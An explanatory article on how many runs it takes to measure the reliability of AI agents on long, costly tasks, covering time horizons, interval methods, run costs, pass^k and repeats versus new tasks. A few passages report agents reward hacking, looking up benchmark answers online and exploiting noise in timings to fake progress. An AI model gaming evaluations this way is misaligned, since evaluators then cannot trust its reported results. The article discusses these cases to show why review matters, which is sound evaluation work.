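# How many runs it takes to measure the reliability of AI agents on long, expensive tasks

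## Reliability curves and the cost of measuring them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Agents succeed more often on short jobs than on long ones. A reliability curve gives the probability of success as a function of the length of the job. Anyone deciding how much work to give an unsupervised agent needs at least a rough version of this curve. For long jobs, each point on the curve is slow and expensive to measure, because one attempt can last days and cost thousands of dollars.

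A *task* is a defined piece of work with a rule for scoring success or failure. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, and a *repeat* is another run of the same agent on the same task. *Task length* is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. It is a proxy for difficulty and can be quite different from the time the agent takes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports a recent reliability curve for research tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents in the course of their work. An agent succeeds if it finishes the task without human intervention. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

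Work of this kind has no answer key, so OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from each session whether the agent had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of the time a human would have taken. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the series, described this method in September, and the November figures come from an updated version of it. OpenAI plotted only points with at least 50 sessions and 50 users, and it left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If those sessions failed more often than the rest, leaving them out made the agents look more reliable than they were.

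Even two points can illustrate a *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. With each band placed at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, success drops 11 percentage points as task length doubles. If that trend per doubling holds at shorter lengths, success reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 20 minutes. The 80% estimate is far outside the data and deserves little trust by itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, takes a similar figure from OpenAI's data: 80% success at about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

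The best-known time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each agent on a suite of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses chosen success rates. To measure task lengths, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining tasks it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The professionals start each task without prior context, so METR thinks its lengths are longer than an expert who knew the project would need. An hour on METR's scale may therefore not represent the same amount of work as an hour on OpenAI's.

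### Three success rates under one name

Suppose an evaluator reports that an agent succeeds 50% of the time on two-hour tasks. The 50% could be the success rate on one task, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if the agent repeated it many times. It could be the average success rate on a fixed set of tasks, such as the two-hour tasks in METR's suite. Or it could be the average over the wider class of work the set represents, say all self-contained software jobs that take a person two hours.

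These quantities can differ widely. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them and never on another third, so an average near 50% describes few individual tasks. They also require different data. Repeating one task measures the success rate on that task. With enough money, repeating every task in a fixed set can measure the average over the set to any precision. Neither adds any information about tasks outside the set, and whoever pays for the evaluation usually cares about the wider class of tasks.

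OpenAI's figures avoid that gap because the sample comes from the work itself, but that work changes from month to month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, both for August to mid-October. An agent that did these two jobs equally often would succeed 52% of the time. If its users shifted to three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to about 66% with no change in the agent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) concludes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement since March.

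A fixed benchmark is better for comparing one month with another because its tasks don't change, but those tasks may be a poor sample of real work. Naam compared a horizon extrapolated from METR's benchmark with the one in OpenAI's internal data and found the benchmark horizon 33 times as long at 80% success. Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. Naam reports estimates that experts in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. The benchmark horizon was also extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured directly. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of more than threefold, which extra repeats on the benchmark could not have revealed.

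### Standard error and confidence intervals

Even with the right tasks, an estimate from a limited number of runs depends partly on luck. If an agent's true success rate on some class of tasks is 46%, the most likely result of 50 independent runs is 23 successes, but one batch might give 19 and another 27. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to chance, here about 7 percentage points.

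A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. If the whole study were repeated many times, the method for computing a 95% interval would produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. For 23 successes in 50 runs, the interval is roughly 32% to 60%. The 95% describes the method rather than this particular interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't, and the evaluator cannot tell which.

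Intervals on time horizons can be much wider and lopsided. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cited METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end was poorly constrained because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR warned on its own page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

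An interval like this accounts only for random sampling error. Broken tasks, cheating agents and an unrepresentative suite shift the estimate without widening the interval, and catching these problems is part of the cost of a careful evaluation.

### What a run costs

Published costs per run range from about $2 to $10,000. At the low end, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs by 9 models on 9 benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. These were mostly relatively small tasks, such as fixing an issue in a code repository, answering an airline customer or filling in a web form. Even at low costs per run, a full evaluation can be expensive. Using later data from the same leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in model provider fees. *EarlyEval*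 (2026) reports more than $2,200 for a single pass of one expensive model over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software engineering tasks.

The top of the range comes from a METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs, which are commonly used for AI training. METR (2026) had agents try to beat a recent record of about 86 seconds. It ran each of six models once, and each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000. The study measured percentage speedup rather than pass or fail, so it provides no success rate, but it is useful for seeing how money is spent on a long run.

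Each agent had continuous access to 32 GPUs for its experiments, and those experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A budget based only on token prices (providers charge by the token, a fragment of text) would have covered around 10–30% of the bill. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and that a better one would cut the experiments' share. On tasks with no experiments to run, tokens make up more of the cost, and their price varies enormously between models. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. Recorded token costs also need checking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs behind 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard using one standard method, because inconsistent accounting had distorted comparisons between agents.

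Spending more money shortens an evaluation only up to a point. Kapoor and colleagues cut an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading it over hundreds of virtual machines, which works when there are many short runs. But extra machines don't shorten a run that takes five days, and an evaluator who wants to see the first results before ordering more runs must wait five days for each batch.

Restarts and human review add more time, as METR's usual process for time-horizon evaluations shows. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks and picks a scaffold that suits it. It then launches six independent runs on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in about a day, but in practice METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough token budget.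 Automatic searches and manual checks flag runs that may contain reward hacking, where an agent gets the score without doing the work, and several people review these runs and settle the final scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

If one run in ten breaks after spending its full budget and has to be restarted, each usable run costs 11% more on average, which is tolerable. Restarts also inflate the measured success rate if staff look for faults only among the failed runs and rerun those where they find one. It is safer to define what counts as a fault before looking at any outcomes.

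Review is worth its cost mainly because it prevents false successes. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also discovered, only after paying for the runs, that a data leak had made one scaffold's results worthless. In the speedrun study, METR re-ran every solution that claimed progress, and the three best intermediate solutions for every $500 of spending, at least 40 times each. Each run took about 86 seconds, so checking one solution took nearly an hour on an eight-GPU machine. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because those two agents had been responding to noise in the timings. The contest's maintainer then read the surviving changes by the two best models and judged some of them too brittle to accept, including a trick that stopped training at the first check that reached the target.

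Because of that cost, the speedrun study ran each model only once. The error bands around METR's curves reflect noise in scoring each solution. They don't include variation between runs of the same model, which can't be estimated from a single run.

An illustrative price for a long run, between the extremes, is $500 with everything included. If every task were long, METR's routine of 1,000 runs would cost $500,000 at that price and $10 million at the speedrun's ceiling of $10,000 per run. The practice of running every task six times developed with a suite in which many tasks are short and cheap.

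### What a new task costs

Each run needs a task, and long tasks are scarce. To create one, someone has to invent a self-contained piece of work, write a scoring rule, test that the rule can't be gamed, and then pay people to do the work so that the task's length can be measured. METR's method counts only successful attempts towards the length, but a skilled contractor who gives up after two days must still be paid for them.

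An illustrative price for building one long task and timing humans on it is $10,000. In the speedrun study, METR assumed a wage of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher. At that rate, three attempts at a 16-hour task would cost $7,200, leaving $2,800 for design, scoring and testing. Three attempts at a 40-hour task would alone cost $18,000, so $10,000 is low for the longest tasks.

At these two prices, a new task costs as much as 20 runs. Later agents can attempt the same task, but it won't stay useful forever. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it added 73 tasks, so it must have dropped about 15 old ones. By November METR needed longer tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published that month's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".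 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks should take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended.

### Four questions and the runs they need

How many runs are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and so does the choice of tasks.

Often the question is whether an agent's success rate is above a threshold. For example, a firm might be willing to delegate eight-hour jobs only if the agent finishes 90% of them. It should spend its money on as many different tasks of about eight hours as it can get, drawn from the jobs it means to delegate. Two-hour tasks are cheaper but almost irrelevant to this question. If the agent's true success rate is 40%, a handful of runs will show that it is below 90%, but if the true rate is 88%, showing this could take hundreds.

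To choose between two agents, an evaluator should run both on the same tasks, so that a hard task counts against both. Tasks that both agents always solve, or both never solve, don't help the comparison, however many times the agents attempt them. The evaluator doesn't need a precise estimate of either agent's success rate, as long as the difference between them is clear.

To find the time horizon, the evaluator needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length where the curve crosses 50%, but does not know that length beforehand. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 went wrong because the suite had plenty of tasks below that length but too few above it.

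Measuring the shape of the whole curve is the most demanding, because it takes runs at every task length, including short tasks where failures are rare and long tasks where successes are rare. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ widely in how long a task they can be trusted with. In OpenAI's October figures, the rough straight line puts the 80% horizon at less than a sixth of the 50% horizon, and a steeper curve through the same midpoint would bring the two much closer together. The high-reliability end is the hardest to measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would take many more very short tasks with dependable human times, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

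## How precisely a given number of runs measures success at one task length

The simplest way to measure reliability is to pick one task length, make n runs and report the share that succeed. The arithmetic below assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that for a given true success rate, the outcome of one run carries no information about the outcome of the next. Repeated runs of a single task fit this assumption when the aim is to measure the success rate on that task. One run on each of n randomly drawn tasks fits it when the aim is to measure the average success rate over a wider class of tasks. Several runs on each of several tasks are not fully independent evidence about the class, and the next section covers that case.

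### The square-root law

Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the true success rate, so that the average score is p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p. A failure lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance of one run, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add up, so the number of successes in n runs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

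standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. It also depends on the success rate, p. With ten runs, the standard error is 16 percentage points if p is 50%, 13 points if it is 80%, and 3 points if it is 99%. In the last case, the agent fails only 1% of the time, so the standard error is about three times as large as the failure rate.

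The success rate p is unknown before the first run, so the cautious choice for planning is 50%, where the standard error is largest. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. An interval of plus or minus 10 points therefore takes about 96 runs, or $48,000 at the illustrative price of $500 a run, and plus or minus 5 points takes about 384 runs, or $192,000.

The next table shows the cost of different numbers of runs and the confidence intervals they give for the success rate if 80% of the runs succeed. The intervals use Edwin Wilson's 1927 method. The last column adds the illustrative $10,000 for building a task to the cost of each run, for an evaluator who needs a new task every time.

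| Successes | 95% interval | Cost of runs | Cost with a new task per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| 32 of 40 | 65% to 90% | $20,000 | $420,000 |
| 128 of 160 | 73% to 85% | $80,000 | $1,680,000 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish an agent that fails half its jobs from one that fails about one in eighteen. Going from 10 runs to 40 costs $15,000 and narrows the interval by about 21 points, or roughly $700 a point. Going from 40 to 160 costs another $60,000 and narrows it by about 12 points, or roughly $5,000 a point. For most decisions about delegation, the first increase is easily worth the cost, but the second is worth it only if the decision depends on whether the success rate is nearer 75% or 85%.

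### Which interval to use with few runs

The textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, but the fit is poor with few runs. The Wald method also calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 10 runs, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which rules out any chance that the agent fails.

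The interval from Wilson's method contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 10 runs. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error would be 12.6 points and the observed 100% would be 1.6 standard errors away, so the interval includes 80%. If the true rate were 70%, the observed rate would be 2.1 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 70%. The lower limit is 72%. The centre of the interval is the success rate the evaluator would get by adding about two successes and two failures to the results.

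The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes the intervals wider.

To compute a Bayesian interval, the evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about p before the runs, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n runs, it becomes a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, replaces each 1 with ½ and so gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the Bayesian interval. People often mistakenly interpret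 confidence intervals this way.

| Method | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 44% to 97% | 69% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 48% to 94% | 72% to 99.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 50% to 96% | 78% to 100% |

All the methods except Wald's give roughly the same result. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the Wald interval's coverage, meaning the share of intervals that contain the true value, and found that it rises and falls erratically as the number of runs changes. For a true rate of 50%, nominal 95% intervals have a coverage of 95.1% with 17 runs, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. More runs can therefore make the stated confidence less accurate, even for success rates near 50%, where textbooks regard the method as safe. For samples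 of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval. They considered Clopper–Pearson wastefully wide unless guaranteed coverage is required. They also proposed a correction to the Jeffreys interval for results at or near 0% and 100%, which would lower the 78% in the table to 69%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the same methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results,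 also did badly. If all ten runs succeed, for example, every resample is also ten successes, so the interval has no width. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size.

The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with true rates that clustered around particular values, such as 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for small samples, but the problem shrank quickly as the samples grew. An interval that is too wide may lead someone to buy unnecessary runs, but that is usually better than trusting an agent because of an interval that is too narrow. The better methods take milliseconds to compute, so there is no reason to use the Wald interval when each run costs $500.

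Even with a good formula, a few runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A pass/fail evaluation of 5 runs costs $2,500, and 3 successes give a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of an AI agent five times each on four tasks. The configurations differed in the underlying model, the time limit, the information provided and other settings. The tasks required agents to find and operate published scientific models, for instance to predict how RNA folds or to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. Each run received a graded score instead of a pass or fail. To compare the tasks, they expressed the uncertainty as a share of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist model's score. The 95% interval around a configuration's five-run average was ±13% of that gap on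 the two steadiest tasks, ±21% on the third and ±92% on the galaxy task. On the galaxy task, five runs could therefore barely distinguish a configuration that was no better than the trivial answer from one that matched the specialist model.

That 92% is partly due to the scoring, because the galaxy score has no lower limit and one terrible run can greatly lower the average. Pass/fail results can't vary as much, but the square-root law applies to both. The typical standard deviation between runs on the galaxy task was 85% of the same distance, and narrowing the interval to the 13% seen on the steadiest tasks would take about 165 runs per configuration, or $82,500 at the illustrative price. Precision differed this much even though all four tasks had the same design and five repeats, so an evaluator who sets the number of runs before knowing how noisy a task is can't be sure of getting a useful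 measurement. These runs also lasted at most 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether runs that last days vary more or less.

### Showing that failures are rare

An evaluator who wants to trust an agent to work unsupervised cares more about the lower end of the interval than about its width. The way to establish a high success rate in the fewest runs is to observe a series without a failure. If the true rate were p, the probability of n successes in a row would be pⁿ. Once pⁿ falls to 5% or less, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above p. This takes log(0.05)/log(p) runs, rounded up.

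| Success rate to exceed | Runs needed without a failure | Cost of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | $7,000 |
| 90% | 29 | $14,500 |
| 95% | 59 | $29,500 |
| 99% | 299 | $149,500 |

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high therefore takes about ten times as many flawless runs. This calculation is one-sided, meaning that it puts the whole 5% risk of error on overestimating the agent, and it takes 29 flawless runs to show a success rate above 90%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its lower end passes 90% only after 36 flawless runs.

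The exact calculation is also safer than Wilson's approximation in this range. Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 84% when failures are extremely rare. With 100 runs, this happens at a failure rate of about 1 in 570. An agent with that failure rate will usually succeed on all 100 runs, but if it fails once, the Wilson interval narrowly excludes the true rate.

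These run counts are minimums, and a good agent can easily fail a test that uses them. Suppose a firm wants a success rate above 90% and requires 29 straight successes before it delegates. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing. The firm can allow for some bad luck by paying for more runs. If it permits one failure, it needs 46 runs ($23,000) to reach the same conclusion, and if it permits two, it needs 61 ($30,500). It has to choose the number of permitted failures beforehand. If it starts with 29 runs and extends the series each time the agent fails, a bad agent gets several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

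Measuring 99% reliability requires diverse tasks and very few errors, as well as many runs. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the time-horizon method's main authors estimated that a 99% time horizon would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each bucket of task lengths, with errors in scoring or in the tasks themselves well below 1%. The 300 is essentially the 299 from the table. At the illustrative prices, building 300 long tasks for one bucket and running each once would cost $3.15 million. That bucket would hold more tasks than METR's whole suite did after its January enlargement.

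Testing on varied tasks matters because rare failures tend to have particular causes. For example, an agent might complete every eight-hour job except the 1% that involve an obscure file format, which it always fails. Its true success rate is 99%. A hundred repeats on each of three tasks that don't involve the format would show 300 successes. If an evaluator draws 300 jobs at random from the real work, there is a 95% chance that at least one involves the format. The 300 runs count as 300 independent samples only if each had a separate chance of including the cause of failure.

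Scoring errors matter because at this level they are as common as real failures. If 1% of tasks are broken, so that no agent could pass them, a suite of 300 contains about three, and a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing every task. Even if just one task in a thousand is broken, a perfect agent would record at least one failure about a quarter of the time. The METR note gives the extreme case, in which bad tasks hold every agent's score to 98% at all lengths. No curve then reaches 99%, so the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. Scoring errors can also raise the measured success rate. For example, a scoring rule that misses two in three failures turns a true rate of 97% into a measured 99%.

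According to the note, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially those where reliability is critical and people can't easily check the result. Under the zero-failure calculation, showing a rate above 98% takes 149 flawless runs, which would cost $74,500, not including the cost of any tasks. For these tasks, it is probably better to fund a careful audit of the scoring rule before paying for the last hundred runs.

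### Succeeding on every attempt at the same task

Some users need an agent that gets the same job right every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k ("pass hat k") to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. On the shop's tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

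If GPT-4o had solved every task with the same 61% probability, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time. Raising the overall success rate to the power k usually gives a number much lower than pass^k, so an evaluator has to estimate pass^k for each task separately and then average the estimates.

The opposite measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work where someone can recognise a good result and discard the others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between pass@k and pass^k, so the choice of measure can change an agent's score by more than many of the gaps between agents on leaderboards.

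To estimate pass^k for one task from c successes in n repeats, Yao and colleagues used

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula counts all the possible groups of k runs and gives the share of them in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 repeats and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%. Each group consists of k separate attempts and has probability pᵏ of being all successes, so the estimate equals pᵏ on average. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

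Estimating pᵏ without bias takes at least k runs. The average value of any estimate based on n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and no such polynomial equals pᵏ for every p when k is larger than n. Measuring pass^8 without bias therefore costs at least $4,000 per long task at the illustrative price, and with exactly eight runs the estimate for that task can only be 0 or 100%.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate of pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed. It can be calculated for any number of runs, but it is too high on average (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). Lucky batches of runs raise the estimate by more than unlucky batches lower it, because the curve pᵏ gets steeper towards 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a true pass^5 of 33%, but this method gives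 41% on average with 10 runs and 37% with 20. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs per task, provides an exact standard error for the estimate. That standard error measures scatter around the estimate's average and leaves out the upward bias, so an estimate with a small standard error can still be inaccurate.

For the unbiased estimate, Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance on one task:

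variance = sum over r from 1 to k of w(r) × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ)

Here w(r) is the probability that two groups of k runs, each picked at random from the same n, have exactly r runs in common. Twenty repeats contain 184,756 groups of ten, but two of these groups share five runs on average, so they tend to succeed or fail together. This overlap makes an estimate of the chance of ten successes in a row much less precise than one from that many independent groups. The next table applies the formula to 20 repeats, costing $10,000, by an agent whose true success rate on the task is 90%.

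| k | True pass^k | Standard error | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7 points | 7% |
| 5 | 59% | 23 points | 38% |
| 10 | 35% | 29 points | 84% |
| 20 | 12% | 33 points | 269% |

When n is much larger than k, the standard error of pass^k is close to kpᵏ⁻¹ times the standard error of the plain success rate. For this agent and k = 5, the multiplier is 3.3. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, pass^5 needs about 11 times as many runs for the same precision. A standard error of 5 points takes 36 runs ($18,000) for the success rate and about 390 ($195,000) for pass^5.

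Far fewer runs are enough when results are averaged over many tasks. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that generate code, concludes that 2k to 4k samples per problem are enough for a stable estimate of pass@k. The advice should carry over to pass^k, because the variance formula is the same for both measures once p and 1 − p change places. But the paper's margins of error are for averages over whole benchmarks, one of which has 974 problems. On that benchmark, random variation between samples moves the average by no more than 2 points, even in the worst case. On a single task, the standard error is 29 points in the table's row for k = 10, which also has 2k repeats. Averaging over a dozen long tasks reduces this error much less than averaging over 974 problems.

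If all n repeats succeed, putting the observed success rate into the variance formula gives an estimated error of zero, the same problem as with the Wald interval. An easy fix for a single task is to compute a Wilson interval for the success rate and raise both ends to the power k. With 20 successes in 20 repeats, the interval for the success rate runs from 84% to 100%, and the interval for pass^10 runs from 17% to 100%.

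## Choosing between more tasks and more repeats of each task

At the illustrative $500 a run, $60,000 pays for 120 runs. An evaluator could run each of 120 tasks once, or each of 20 tasks six times. Using 120 tasks gives a more precise estimate of how the agent does on the wider class of work. But if only 20 tasks exist, building another 100 at the illustrative $10,000 each would cost $1 million. The better choice depends on how often repeats of the same task agree and on what a new task costs.

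### Variance between tasks and within tasks

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a class of work and runs an agent N times on each. Each task has its own true success rate, p. The *between-task variance*, B, is the variance of p across tasks. The *within-task variance*, W, measures how much outcomes differ between repeats of the same task. It is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run's outcome.

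Chance enters twice. The tasks in the draw may be easier or harder than average, which adds a variance of B for each task. The observed success rate over N repeats also differs from the task's true rate, which adds W/N on average. The observed rate on one task therefore has a variance of B + W/N, and averaging over M independent tasks divides this by M:

variance of the average = B/M + W/(MN)

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the second. A variance of B/M would remain even if the exact success rate on each of the M tasks were known, because another draw would have produced a different mix of tasks.

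B and W always add up to the average success rate times the average failure rate, which is 0.25 when both rates are 50%. With one run per task, the formula becomes the square-root law from the previous section, no matter how the total is split between B and W.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a convenient case in which tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. B, the variance between tasks, is then 1/12, and W, the average variance between runs of the same task, is 1/6. Compared with a single run per task, two repeats cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half and six by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

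Milletarì and Kundu simulated this case with 20 tasks and 20 repeats of each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Pooling the 400 runs as if they were independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of 43% to 53%, which is about a third as wide as it should be. When they extended the simulation to 100 repeats per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, even though the data still covered only 20 tasks.

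To get the right standard error, the evaluator should average the repeats of each task, then divide the standard deviation of the M task averages by the square root of M. This includes both kinds of variance, since each task average has a variance of B + W/N. With 20 tasks, a 95% interval should extend about 2.1 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, because the standard deviation of 20 averages is only a rough estimate.

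Pooling is an easy mistake to make. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the two-level formula to choose a design but recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error on real data. They ran 16 language models on 99 programming problems from LeetCode, five times per problem with each of two prompts. The pooled intervals for performance on new problems were typically about half as wide as they should have been.

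### What a repeat is worth

The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share of a single run's variance that lies between tasks:

r = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if the agent has the same success rate on every task, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. At 1, repeating a task gives no new information.

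Replacing B with r(B + W) and W with (1 − r)(B + W) turns the variance formula into (B + W)/(MN) × (1 + (N − 1)r). With MN independent runs, the variance would be just (B + W)/(MN). The repeats therefore inflate it by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r, and dividing the actual number of runs by this factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = MN / (1 + (N − 1)r)

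The next table applies this to 20 tasks.

| Repeats per task | Cost of runs | Effective runs, r = 1/3 | Effective runs, r = 0.5 | Effective runs, r = 0.7 | Effective runs, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | $30,000 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 21 |
| 6 | $60,000 | 45 | 34 | 27 | 22 |
| Unlimited | – | 60 | 40 | 29 | 22 |

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, as Miller assumes, r is 1/3, and six repeats of 20 tasks give as much information as 45 independent runs. If r is 0.7, they give only as much as about 27. In that case, the 100 runs after the first run of each task cost $50,000 and add about as much information as seven independent runs. However many times each task is repeated, the effective sample size can't exceed M/r, so the bottom row of the table is finite.

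### How alike repeats are in practice

Assuming that success rates are spread evenly makes repeats look more useful than they usually are. Under that assumption, six runs of a task would give mixed results 71% of the time, but GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon. If that share comes from six runs per task, METR's usual number, and success rates follow a beta distribution centred on 50%, then r is about 0.7.

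*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found similar agreement across METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models. When a model's runs on a single task were grouped together, they all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the groups. If task length alone determined a model's chance of success and all runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are so much shorter or longer than a given model's time horizon that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The actual figure is higher still because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. An evaluator who plans repeats as if every four-hour task were equally hard will therefore overestimate how much those repeats add.

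Other recent results mostly put r between 0.5 and 0.8. In the LeetCode experiment, r had a median of 0.74 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10. Its r was about 0.66. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents attempted 250 security repair tasks four times each. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 44 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 66. Those counts imply that r was a little under 0.8 for Astra and roughly 0.65 for Opus 5.5.

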